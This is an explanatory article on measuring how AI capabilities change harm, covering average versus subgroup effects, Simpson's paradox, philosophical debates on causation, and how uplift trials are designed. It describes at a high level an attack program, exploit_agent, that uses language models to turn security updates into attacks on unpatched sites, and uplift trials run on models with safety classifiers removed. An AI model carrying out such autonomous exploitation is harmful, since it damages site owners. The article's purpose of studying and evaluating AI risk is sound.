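# Average and subgroup effects of AI capabilities on benefit and harm

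## What does it mean to measure an AI capability's effect on harm?

An AI capability is something that an AI system can do, such as translate a text or find a flaw in a program. Many capabilities are dual-use, meaning that some people can use them to prevent harm and others to cause it. Measuring a capability's effect on harm means comparing the harm that occurs when people have access to it with the harm that would occur if they didn't. The effect depends on who gets access and what tools they already had.

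Finding flaws in software is a good first example because repairing a program and breaking into it both begin with that task. In October 2026, a serious weakness in PHP, a programming language behind tens of millions of web applications, became public. Two members of a cyber-defence consortium led by OpenAI had found it independently, apparently with AI. But according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, somebody accidentally released a video of the weakness before the repair was ready, and other people used AI to reconstruct the problem and work out how to exploit it.

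The next month Google reported on a server, left open to the internet, that held a program called exploit_agent. The program connects to several large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT). It compares the code of popular website software before and after each security update, identifies the flaw that the update fixed, then writes an attack and launches it at sites that have not yet updated. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google's researchers had never before seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in through them without human involvement. The operator of exploit_agent was using the same capability as the people who found the PHP weakness.

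### Potential outcomes, averages and pathways

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing two potential outcomes for the same person over the same period. Y(1) is the outcome if the person has access to the AI system, and Y(0) is the outcome if they do not. The effect of access on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). If Y is the number of break-ins, a negative effect means that access prevented some.

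A system administrator either had the AI tool last year or did not, so we can never observe that year's outcomes both with and without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He also insisted that an effect is always relative to some alternative. "The effect of AI access" therefore has no definite size until we specify what people without access use instead, which might be a search engine, last year's model or nothing. We also need to define the treatment. Hernán and Robins, in *Causal Inference* (2024), point out that "the causal effect of aspirin" is meaningless until one names the dose and duration. Likewise, "access to AI" could mean a model with its safety filters on or off.

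Holland's statistical solution to this problem is to estimate the effect on a population instead of on an individual. The mean of Y(1) − Y(0) across the population equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0), and those two means can be estimated from different people, the first from a group with AI access and the second from a group without it. The average treatment effect is this mean difference in outcome between a population with AI access and the same population without it.

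The table illustrates these terms with four imaginary people. Ana and Ben each look after a web server, and the table shows the number of break-ins they each suffer in a year. Carla and Dev are attackers, and the table shows the number they each commit in a year. Their targets all belong to people outside this group, so no break-in appears twice.

| Person | Role | Break-ins without access, Y(0) | Break-ins with access, Y(1) | Effect of access |
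|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | runs a shop's server | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Ben | runs a hospital's server | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Carla | novice attacker | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Dev | experienced attacker | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Average | | 3 | 2.75 | −0.25 |

The average treatment effect is a quarter of a break-in fewer per person. No real study could fill in this table, because researchers would observe only one of the two outcomes for each person. Suppose they randomly give two of the four people access and compare the average number of break-ins in each pair. There are six possible pairs to give access to, and the resulting estimates range from −2.5 to +2, with an average of −0.25, the true value. Random choice therefore makes the estimate right on average, though with four people any single estimate could be badly off. A larger study narrows the range, but no study of any size can recover the individual effects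 in the last column, because Ana's effect, for example, is a comparison with a year she did not live through.

A subgroup effect is the average treatment effect within a defined part of the population. It is −2 for the two defenders and +1.5 for the two attackers. The overall average can therefore be near zero even when the subgroup effects are sizeable and opposite in sign. Researchers have to define subgroups by something fixed before access begins, such as a job or years of experience. If they grouped people by their skill afterwards, they would be grouping them partly by the AI system's effect.

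A pathway is a causal route from AI access to an outcome, and one person can have several. Suppose Ben patches faster with the AI system, which prevents two break-ins. He also lets it write some code for the hospital's website, and a new flaw in that code leads to one extra break-in. His effect of −1 is the sum of −2 and +1. Splitting the population into defenders and attackers would not separate these two pathways, because both involve Ben.

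The net effect is the sum of the effects of all beneficial and harmful pathways on one outcome. For total break-ins among these four people, faster patching contributes −5 (three from Ana, two from Ben), flawed new code contributes +1 and faster attacks contribute +3. The net effect is −1, an average of −0.25 per person. These contributions can simply be added because the pathways in this invented example do not affect one another, although real pathways often do.

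### Benchmark scores, uplift and harm

In reports about AI, "effect" can refer to different measurements. A benchmark score measures how well a model does by itself on a fixed set of test tasks. Uplift is the change in what people can do when they have access to AI, compared with using only the tools they already have. Harm is what happens in the world, such as break-ins, thefts, illnesses and deaths.

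A benchmark score doesn't show how much uplift a model provides, partly because it doesn't compare what a person can do with the model to what they could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gives an example from biology. Language models can produce accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but people can also find such information by searching the public internet. Researchers who consider only the model's answers may reach a very different conclusion from those who consider both sources.

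The effect of a capability also depends on how well the person can use the AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift experiments. One of them, from an AI company, expected little uplift in a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. The model's benchmark score could stay the same over those six months. For this reason, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend measuring people alone, the AI system alone, and people working with the AI system. If people with AI do no better than the AI system alone, they may just be passing on its answers.

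A benchmark comes closer to measuring uplift for Exploit_agent than for a chatbot, because the operator contributes little once the program is running. A test of the model alone, given the same tools, is therefore better evidence of what the operator can do. But the test doesn't measure what attackers could do without the program. They were comparing old code with new long before language models existed, and the uplift is whatever the program adds to that.

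Measuring uplift does not establish how much harm will follow. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they give proxy tasks to students or professionals, whose motives differ. They also have to limit the methods participants may use, and one expert told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on pathways nobody studied. Uplift studies can also overestimate harm, because a person who writes a working attack in a laboratory may never find a target or want one.

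Two episodes in Google's report, summarised in Infobae's *Google detectó hackers que usan IA para fabricar ataques* (2026), show that the ability to produce attacks can be only loosely connected to actual damage. After two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, became public in August 2026, security researchers used language models to produce working attacks in less than a day. Four days later, reports emerged of an attacker who had probably also used such models and had struck hundreds of organisations. After the PHP repair, hundreds of supposed attack programs, probably AI-generated, appeared but did not work. Their main harm was the time defenders spent checking them one by one.

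The effect of access on one person can also depend on who else has access. Suppose Ana's AI system finds a flaw in a widely used program, she reports it, and the program's maker repairs it for everyone. Carla's attack now fails, although nothing about Carla has changed. Hernán and Robins use the term interference for cases where one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. When interference occurs, the effect of access on Carla is not well defined unless we specify who else has access. An experiment gives the capability to a few dozen people, while a public release gives it to millions, including defenders. Even a perfect measurement of Carla's uplift would therefore not show how many break-ins follow a release.

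Figures on harm itself exist, but they are hard to interpret as effects of an AI capability. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that Project Glasswing, through which the AI company Anthropic gave selected companies and researchers access to a specialised model, found more than 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. Citing Google, it adds that attackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws disclosed in the first half of the year. That small share is somewhat reassuring, but the number of exploited flaws could still have grown, because monthly disclosures roughly doubled over the same months. Infobae reports that Google counted an average of 8 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the maker knows of them) a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with a peak of 22 in August.

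None of these figures is a causal effect, because nobody has observed a 2026 without AI to compare them with. A beneficial capability can also fail to produce a benefit. Finding a flaw prevents no harm until somebody installs the patch, and the same editorial cites a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting.

### Rival meanings of "uplift"

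Organisations that publish on uplift use the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares their usage. RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) has described uplift studies as assessing how bad actors might use AI systems to carry out harmful tasks. Anthropic concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and gives no methodological definition. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has used it to mean a change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

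Ana's improvement counts as uplift in RAND's sense but falls outside a study of bad actors. Two institutes could therefore study the same model and both be correct, even if one reported large uplift and the other reported none. A study of only bad actors also cannot measure the net effect, because it leaves out defenders. Kelly and colleagues note that "uplift" implies improvement, although a treatment effect can be negative or zero. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because some of these studies find no gain, but it remains in use. We use the broad sense here because it is more useful, and we name the users each time.

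People who agree on what an effect on harm means may still express its size differently. Vaccaro and colleagues study harmful capability uplift, the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow, and propose measuring it as the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. If performance is measured by break-ins, Dev's ratio is 1.2 and Carla's is infinite, because she starts from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag that the AI system has turned a harmless person into a threat. That flag is useful, but Carla's ratio would also be infinite if access had taken her from no break-ins to one in ten years, so the plain difference is better for adding up harm.

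### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues did the most to establish the term in AI policy. They were writing about open foundation models, which are large general-purpose models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises an earlier brief in which several of them urged policymakers to consider marginal risk. Uplift concerns what a person can do, whereas marginal risk also depends on society's defences because it concerns the risk society faces.

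Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models. The analyst identifies the threat and who poses it, describes the existing risk and defences without open models, gathers evidence of the risk the models add, assesses how easily new defences could counter it, and states the assumptions. In their example, automated detection of software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had tools for it, defenders could use the same models, and they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the task with open models.

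That judgement dates from February 2024, when no cases were known. Exploit_agent is now a known case, since it draws partly on models installed on the operator's own computers, which in practice are usually open models. Its discovery does not measure marginal risk, because it does not show how many of those break-ins would have happened anyway. Kapoor and colleagues listed the assumptions behind their judgement, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Both of these now need checking again.

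The choice of starting point can also make marginal risk look smaller than it is. If each of five successive models allows two more break-ins than the one before, each release has a marginal risk of two, but the five together add ten. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem. Comparing each model only with its predecessor is reasonable when deciding about that one release, but it misses the accumulated change.

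Marginal risk also counts only harms. Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework offers no way to weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, and that it does not account for what society loses when a developer withholds a model. In the table, the marginal risk from misuse is the three extra break-ins by Carla and Dev, but giving all four people access reduces the total number of break-ins by one.

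## How can an average effect hide opposite effects?

How far beneficial and harmful effects cancel in an average depends on the size of each group as well as on what access does within it. The average effect in a population is the sum, over its groups, of each group's share of the population times the average effect in that group:

average effect = (share of group 1 × effect in group 1) + (share of group 2 × effect in group 2) + …

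The formula holds as long as everyone belongs to exactly one group. In the table of Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, half the people are defenders and half are attackers, so the average is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25, the same figure as before.

### An invented example with 1,000 intrusions

This example uses invented numbers. A country has 1,000 computer intrusions a year when nobody has a certain AI capability. A developer then gives 10,000 defenders and 100 malicious users access to the capability. Each defender prevents 0.02 intrusions a year, and each malicious user adds 1.8.

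| Group | People with access | Effect per person per year | Total effect per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 10,000 | −0.02 | −200 |
| Malicious users | 100 | +1.8 | +180 |
| Everyone | 10,100 | −0.002 | −20 |

Access to the capability lets defenders prevent 200 intrusions and malicious users cause 180 others, so the total falls from 1,000 to 980, or by 2%. An analyst who saw only the totals would probably conclude that the capability did almost nothing, especially since a count of about 1,000 can easily move by 30 from year to year by chance. The total would also be 980 if defenders prevented 20 intrusions and malicious users added none, or if defenders prevented 900 and malicious users added 880. No analysis of the total alone can distinguish between these cases.

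Malicious users are only about 1% of the people with access, but the effect on each of them is 90 times as large as the effect on a defender, so the average depends heavily on who is sampled. A study that recruited equal numbers from the two groups would find an average of 0.89 extra intrusions per person, although access reduces intrusions in the country as a whole. A study of defenders alone would find 0.02 fewer per person. Neither figure would apply to the whole country, even though both would be correct for the people sampled. The mix of users also matters when researchers use a study result to estimate harm, because just twelve more malicious users would turn the country's fall in intrusions into a rise.

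Each subgroup effect is also an average, so it can hide opposite effects in the same way. Perhaps 9,000 of the defenders prevent 0.03 intrusions each, while the other 1,000 trust the AI system's advice too readily and suffer 0.07 additional intrusions each. The defenders would still prevent 200 intrusions overall (270 minus 70), and the table would be the same.

### Opposing pathways in one person

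In the intrusion example, access affects different people in opposite directions. The philosopher Germund Hesslow described a case in 1976 in which opposite effects occur in the same person. As *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) retells it, contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, the formation of blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. Among fertile, sexually active women under 35 who do not smoke, the pill lowers the overall probability of thrombosis because preventing pregnancy removes more risk than the pill adds directly.

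In an example with invented numbers, a woman has a 50% chance of becoming pregnant this year if she does not take the pill, and no chance if she does. Her baseline risk of thrombosis is 1 in 10,000. Pregnancy would add 20 in 10,000, and the pill itself adds 4 in 10,000. Her total risk is 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 in 10,000 without the pill and 1 + 4 = 5 in 10,000 with it. The pill therefore lowers her risk by 6 in 10,000, because preventing pregnancy lowers it by 10 in 10,000 and the pill's direct effect raises it by 4 in 10,000.

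Dividing such women into subgroups would not reveal the two pathways, because the effect is −6 in every subgroup. If the chance of pregnancy were 20% instead of 50%, the two pathways would cancel and the effect would be zero for each woman. Researchers could then compare women by age, weight or anything else and find no effect in any subgroup, although the pill would still be causing some cases of thrombosis and preventing others. Finding no effect in any subgroup is therefore not evidence that a treatment does nothing.

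Such cases are common. According to *Routes, Processes, and Chance Lowering Causes* (2004), moderate drinking raises a form of cholesterol that protects against heart disease, but it can also raise homocysteine, which increases the risk. Ben's case is similar, since he patches faster but his new code is flawed.

Opposing pathways can also produce subgroups with opposite effects. A woman who cannot become pregnant gets no benefit from the pathway through pregnancy, so with the same invented numbers the pill raises her risk from 1 to 5 in 10,000. If a study mixed her with fertile women, its average could hide both the opposing pathways and the opposing subgroups. This may be one reason philosophers had trouble separating the two problems. Weinberger (2019), in *Path-Specific Effects*, argues that they tried to explain the pill's double role by differences between women, when the question is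 what would happen to the same woman if the pill acted on her through only one pathway. Answering that question takes mediation analysis, a formal method of splitting pathways.

### Simpson's paradox

An overall comparison can make a capability look harmful even when it helps every group. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, 2,000 organisations choose whether to use an AI tool that looks for flaws in their systems. Those that attackers often target are much more likely to want it.

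| Organisations | Break-ins among those using the tool | Break-ins among those not using it |
|---|---|---|
| Often targeted | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Rarely targeted | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

The tool reduces break-ins in both groups, by 10 percentage points among the often targeted and by 5 among the rarely targeted. Yet in the bottom row, the tool appears to raise the risk from 16% to 25%. This is because 80% of the organisations using the tool are often targeted, compared with 20% of those not using it, so the bottom row mostly compares often targeted organisations with rarely targeted ones.

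This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 article by the statistician E. H. Simpson, although textbooks already described it by then. *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (Cartwright, 1979) illustrates it with smoking and heart disease. If smokers exercised much more than other people, and exercise protected the heart more than smoking damaged it, smokers could have less heart disease than non-smokers. Smoking would still increase heart disease both among people who exercise and among people who don't.

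Dividing the data into groups exposes the problem only if the analyst chooses the right groups. Cartwright discusses a case in which Berkeley's graduate school admitted a smaller share of women than of men. When statisticians compared applicants within each of the 85 departments, the difference mostly disappeared, because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Cartwright points out that nobody would have accepted this defence of Berkeley if the difference had disappeared only after dividing applicants by how well they could roller-skate. We need to know something about causes before we can decide which comparison to believe, in this case that the choice of department affects an applicant's chance of admission and skating ability doesn't.

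Some divisions make unrelated things appear related. In Weinberger's example, the flow from a bathtub's tap is unrelated to the size of its drain, but among baths with the same depth of water, those with bigger drains must have faster taps. An analyst who compared only organisations that had suffered a break-in could likewise see a false link between their defences and their attackers' skill, because both affect whether a break-in happens.

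Random assignment removes Simpson's paradox because it makes often-targeted organisations equally common in both arms of the trial, apart from chance differences. Suppose researchers randomly gave the tool to half the organisations in each group. We would expect 175 break-ins among the 1,000 organisations with the tool (150 at often-targeted organisations and 25 at rarely targeted ones) and 250 among the 1,000 without it (200 and 50). The difference is −7.5 percentage points, as the averaging formula gives for two equal groups with effects of −10 and −5.

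Random assignment does not separate opposite effects in different people or opposing pathways in one person. If researchers randomly gave access to half of the 10,000 defenders and half of the 100 malicious users, they would correctly estimate an average effect of about −0.002 intrusions per person, but that figure would combine the intrusions defenders prevented with those malicious users caused. A randomised trial of the pill would likewise correctly estimate its overall effect on thrombosis without separating the two pathways, which both operate in every woman who takes it. A critic who says that a well-run trial "averages over" opposite effects can therefore accept that the average is correct and still object that it leaves out the separate effects.

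### Does a cause have to work the same way in everyone?

Philosophers have disagreed about whether an average of opposite effects counts as a causal fact. The dispute began with attempts to define causes by probability. The simplest definition, that a cause makes its effect more likely, is inadequate because of Simpson's paradox.

Cartwright opens with a letter in which her insurer told her that its customers live longer on average than those of commercial companies, but that buying one of its policies would not lengthen her life. She argued that only causal facts can explain why quitting smoking is an effective strategy for living longer and buying the policy isn't. To connect causes with probabilities, she proposed that C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation where all the other causes of E are held fixed. In symbols, P(E | C and K) > P(E | K) for every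 K, where K is one complete combination of the other factors that cause or prevent E. She makes an exception for situations in which E is certain anyway. With n other factors, each present or absent, there are 2ⁿ combinations to check. The requirement that C raise the probability of E in every combination later became known as contextual unanimity.

Cartwright considered the objection that a cause might raise the probability of its effect in some situations and not in others. She replied that the cause must then either be correlated with something else that affects the outcome, as in Simpson's paradox, or interact with another factor. For example, an acid or an alkaline poison may kill a person who swallows it alone, but swallowing both may do no harm. She proposed describing the causes more narrowly, so that acid without alkali causes death and acid with alkali does not.

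In the intrusion example, this means claiming that access prevents intrusions when the user is a defender and causes them when the user is malicious, instead of claiming that the capability prevents or causes intrusions in general. These narrower claims are more useful than the average for understanding the capability's effects. But they are only as reliable as our knowledge of the groups, and they would be false if the AI system caused some defenders to suffer more intrusions.

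Ellery Eells developed the unanimity view further. According to Weinberger, Eells called a factor positive if it raises the probability of the effect in every background situation in a population, negative if it lowers that probability in every one, neutral if it never changes it, and mixed if it raises it in some and lowers it in others. By this standard the AI capability is mixed for intrusions. We can tell from the label that an average may mislead, but not how large the opposite effects are. The capability would still be mixed if the 100 malicious users together added one intrusion a year instead of 180.

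The pill is a harder case for the unanimity view. Cartwright's 1979 rule holds other causes fixed, but not steps between the cause and the effect, such as pregnancy. Among the fertile women in Hesslow's case, the pill lowers the probability of thrombosis in every background situation, so the rule classes it only as preventing thrombosis and leaves out its direct harm. Cartwright later argued that pregnancy should be held fixed for women in whom the pill was not what prevented it.

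Eells objected to Cartwright's later rule with an example. Suppose calling someone makes their phone ring 90% of the time, and a device also makes it ring at random. By coincidence, the device sets it off every time you call. Under the rule, we would hold the ringing fixed in all these cases and conclude that calling has no influence on whether the person answers, which is plainly wrong. Weinberger agrees with this objection but thinks Eells was wrong to conclude that a single population of women could not contain two distinct effects of the pill on thrombosis.

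#### Dupré's defence of averages

John Dupré argued against the unanimity requirement in *Probabilistic Causality Emancipated* (1984). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* summarises his main counterexample, a very rare gene that causes smoking to lower the risk of lung cancer in people who carry it. Under the unanimity requirement, discovering a few people with this gene would mean that smoking does not cause lung cancer in humans, which hardly anyone would accept.

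Dupré proposed that a cause needs to raise the probability of its effect only in a fair sample, one that has the same mix of relevant characteristics as the whole population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes this as a weighted average. C causes E if and only if

Σ P(E | C and B) × P(B) > Σ P(E | not C and B) × P(B),

where the sum runs over all background situations B, and P(B) is the share of the population in each. Subtracting the right side from the left gives the averaging formula at the start of this section, with background situations as the groups. By Dupré's standard the capability prevents intrusions in the invented country, though only just, and the pill prevents thrombosis among the women in Hesslow's case.

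Eells called average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". He worried that an average depends on accidental facts about who is in the population. If smoking protected people who exercise and harmed people who don't, whether smoking caused heart attacks would depend on how many people exercised. Similarly, in the invented country, twelve more malicious users would change the capability from preventing intrusions on average to causing them.

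Dupré (1990), in *Probabilistic Causality*, saw nothing wrong with this consequence. Smoking might have protected us if our biochemistry had been different, so he saw no reason why its effect shouldn't also depend on our exercise habits. He also saw no contradiction in saying that smoking causes heart attacks in the whole population and prevents them in one part of it, because the second fact supplements the first.

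Eells had answered the rare-gene example by making causal claims relative to a population, so that smoking causes lung cancer among people without the gene. Dupré replied that we would then almost never know which population our claims are about, because we can't rule out some undiscovered minority. He also calculated that 31 factors affecting heart attacks would give 2³¹ combinations, or more than two billion, so many would contain nobody and most others very few people. No study could check that smoking raises the risk in each. It also seemed arbitrary to him to require an effect to have the same direction everywhere but let its strength vary.

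Dupré's argument that matters most for measurement concerns controlled experiments, which he regarded as the best evidence we have about causes. These experiments reveal average effects, so if averages were no evidence about causes, a well-run trial would show only that the treatment raises the probability somewhere.

Dupré is right that an average from a good trial is a causal fact about the population studied, but as Eells argues, it may not hold for another population. This is a serious limitation for AI capabilities, because the mix of users can change quickly. In practice, the two sides are closer than their dispute suggests. Cartwright used unanimity only to define causal laws. To judge whether a strategy is effective when we don't know which background situation we are in, she averaged over the possible situations, weighted by their probabilities. Her formula has almost the same form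 as Dupré's.

#### Net and component effects

Hitchcock thinks Eells and Dupré had nothing to disagree about because they had defined two different, equally legitimate concepts. Eells wanted causal claims that resemble laws of nature and stay true when the make-up of a population changes, while Dupré wanted the quantity that experiments measure. Neither concept can replace the other, because if a trial finds that smoking raises the average risk of cancer, we still can't tell from that result whether it raises the risk for everyone.

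For the pill, Hitchcock uses a further distinction, which he introduced in *A Tale of Two Effects* (2001). A component effect is the effect along one route, and the component effects together produce the net effect. One component effect of the pill is to prevent thrombosis by preventing pregnancy, and another is to cause thrombosis. In Hesslow's case, the net effect is to prevent it. People who ask whether the pill causes thrombosis could be asking about any of these effects, which explains why both "yes" and "no" seem right.

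Whether the net effect or a component effect matters depends on the decision. Hitchcock imagines a sexually active woman who refuses the pill because it causes thrombosis. She is making a mistake, because the net effect matters for her decision and her risk of thrombosis is higher without the pill. But a manufacturer could not turn down a request for a safer pill by replying that the existing one already prevents thrombosis. The component effect is a harm that manufacturers could remove, and Hitchcock notes that they had largely done so since Hesslow wrote.

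Ben's case works the same way. If his only choices are to use the AI system as it is or not use it at all, he should use it, because it reduces his break-ins by one. But he or the developer might be able to keep the faster patching and stop the flawed code.

In the intrusion example, each person has only one pathway, so the net and component effects are the same for any individual. If the treatment is instead releasing the capability to everybody, the country is a single unit with one pathway through defenders (−200) and another through malicious users (+180), so its net and component effects differ. The same numbers can therefore describe opposite subgroup effects when the treatment is access for a person, or opposing pathways when it is release to a society.

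Weinberger thinks Hitchcock's peace settlement leaves unexplained, as both sides had, which background factors researchers must take into account to avoid confounding, a misleading association like the one in the bottom row of the organisations table. Later work on causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, supplied an answer. Researchers have to block every non-causal route between treatment and outcome, for example by comparing cases that match on any common cause, but they don't have to hold every cause of the outcome fixed. A factor that affects break-ins but has no connection with who uses the tool can vary freely without biasing the average, so researchers can get a trustworthy average without checking two billion combinations. In *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, Weinberger argues that the older theorists put so much weight on whether causes raise probabilities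 because they lacked an adequate theory of confounding.

### When an average is not misleading

If a capability's effects on all groups have the same sign, the average has that sign too. For example, if access prevents three break-ins for Ana and one for Ben, the average change of −2 correctly indicates that both benefit, although it slightly understates the benefit to Ana and overstates the benefit to Ben. When no effects are opposite, an average near zero also means that access does little to most people, though it could still greatly affect a very few. Establishing that the effects share a sign requires evidence about subgroups, or a good reason to think that nobody is affected in the other direction, because the average alone cannot establish this.

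An average is also the right figure, even when the effects are opposite, if the only choice is all or nothing for exactly the population and outcome that researchers measured. If the invented country must give access to all 10,100 people or to none, and only the number of intrusions matters, then the total of 20 fewer intrusions is enough to make the choice. Knowing that this total combines −200 and +180 would not change it.

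Hitchcock notes that the average effect of smoking predicts what a tobacco tax will do to cancer rates only if, among other things, the tax applies uniformly to everyone and the effect of smoking doesn't depend on how many people smoke. Access to AI can violate both conditions. If a fee made half the defenders but none of the malicious users give up access, the result would change from 20 fewer intrusions to 80 more. Interference between users also makes the effect of access on an attacker depend on how many defenders have it.

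The average must also measure the right outcome. Suppose the 200 intrusions that defenders prevent would have cost $10,000 each, while the 180 that malicious users add cost $50,000 each. Access then saves $2 million and causes $9 million in damage, so the country is $7 million worse off even though it has 20 fewer intrusions.

The average is the wrong figure for anyone who knows which group they belong to. Cartwright's rule for strategies is to average only over the situations that are still possible, given what the person deciding knows. A system administrator considering the tool for her own server knows that she is a defender, so the figure for her is −0.02 intrusions a year, ten times the national average. A developer that can tell defenders from malicious users can give access to only some users, so its decision about access depends on both subgroup effects.

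## How is an uplift study designed?

Most uplift studies are randomised trials in which people with and without AI access attempt the same tasks. Random assignment can't make up for unsuitable participants, tools or tasks. A trial can also meet every standard for medical trials and still estimate the wrong quantity for the decision it is meant to inform.

Two recent works cover most of the choices in designing an uplift study. One is Paskov, Wei and colleagues' *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the latest write-up of RAND-led interviews with 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials. Six concerned biology, and seven were meant at least partly to find out how much AI could help an attacker in the worst case. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000. The median was 110, and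 only three studies had more than 1,000. Three of the 16 will probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons.

The practitioners described nine difficulties. Paskov and colleagues judge that four, such as finding suitable participants, are familiar from other fields and that the usual remedies mostly still work. Four more, including the choice of control condition, have precedents, but the usual remedies fall short. They consider only one, a treatment that changes during the trial, peculiar to language models. These judgements rest on a narrow group of 16 practitioners, 14 of whom worked at American institutions and only one of whom worked for an AI company. RAND issued an earlier version of the paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, as a working paper that may not have had formal peer review.

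Kelly and colleagues offer 33 guidelines adapted from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. The guidelines cover whether a study measures what it claims to, whether AI access caused the difference, who the result applies to, whether the statistics are sound and whether other people can check the work. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves a study, and that smaller teams may struggle to afford to follow them.

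### The decision and the estimand

The design should start from the decision the study will inform, because that decision determines the estimand, the exact quantity to estimate. An estimand specifies a population, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute wanted to know how AI changes the risk from attackers less skilled than expert hackers, so even a rigorous trial of experts could have been of little use to it. The institute commissioned the trial in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

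Estimands that differ only in time are easy to confuse. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that studies usually measure how well people use AI for a task now, while the safety question is often how well they would do a few years after a launch, once they have had practice. The current figure may be enough for a developer that can withdraw access later. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs an estimate for the later date, because it can't take the weights back. A study of today's users will probably underestimate that later performance.

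Researchers also have to choose whether to estimate the effect of offering access or the effect of using it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an eight-week laboratory trial, some participants with access hardly used the models, while others used up to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Suppose 60% of the people offered access use it, and 8% of everyone offered access succeed, compared with 5% of the control group. The offer then raises the success rate by 3 percentage points. If it has no effect on people who don't use the models, the effect on those who do is 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points. Kelly and colleagues recommend treating the effect of the offer as the main result because it compares the groups as they were randomly assigned. For misuse, the effect on users may be more relevant, since a determined attacker would probably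 use the tool.

### Who takes part

Real attackers would not volunteer for a study of misuse, and researchers could not ethically give them practice if they did, so studies use stand-ins. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. A student on an hourly wage may give up where a determined attacker would keep trying, but the AI system could help either of them more. Researchers also use stand-ins to save money. One practitioner who studied legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

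Narrow eligibility criteria make a study's result easier to interpret. The biology trial admitted only adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques, so its result applies to novices, not to trained biologists.

Finding enough suitable people takes a large effort. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested an unreleased model in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. After checking each registrant by hand, the researchers had 527 usable red teams, meaning participants who play the attacker. They also tried to give their three experimental groups the same mix of experience with language models, so that no group would do better simply because its members had more practice. Kelly and colleagues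 recommend measuring AI skill and subject expertise beforehand and then randomising separately within each level.

### The control condition

The practitioners' studies varied widely in what the control group could use. Some allowed only a basic internet search, while others provided human experts or other software. If the control group has fewer tools than a real attacker, the AI system will look more dangerous than it is. In the biology trial, for instance, the internet group could read online forums but not post questions on them. A real novice could ask for help there, so this rule may have raised the measured uplift.

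It is also now hard to give a control group internet access without AI, because search engines put AI answers above their results. The biology trial used firewalls to block all known language-model tools. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. Both methods give the control group a version of the internet that most people no longer use. This comparison is useful for measuring what language models add in total, but a developer deciding whether to release one more model needs a control group that can use the models already available.

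The groups should differ only in their access to AI. If the AI group also gets a better interface or extra coaching, the researchers can't tell how much of the gain came from AI. Kelly and colleagues suggest giving the control group an identical interface with the AI features disabled.

### The model and its safeguards

Commercial models often refuse dangerous requests, and many developers add separate programs, called classifiers, that detect and block them. If researchers leave these safeguards on and find no uplift, the model may have refused to help, in which case the result will no longer apply once someone bypasses the safeguards. The biology trial therefore used models without safety classifiers. Such a study estimates how much a model helps someone who has bypassed its safeguards, and it may overstate how much the protected service would help an ordinary user.

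The model may also change during the trial. One practitioner noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with the control group remains valid, but it estimates the effect of a changing system. If the update reaches only some of them, participants in the same group receive different treatments. Researchers can avoid both problems if the developer guarantees them a fixed version.

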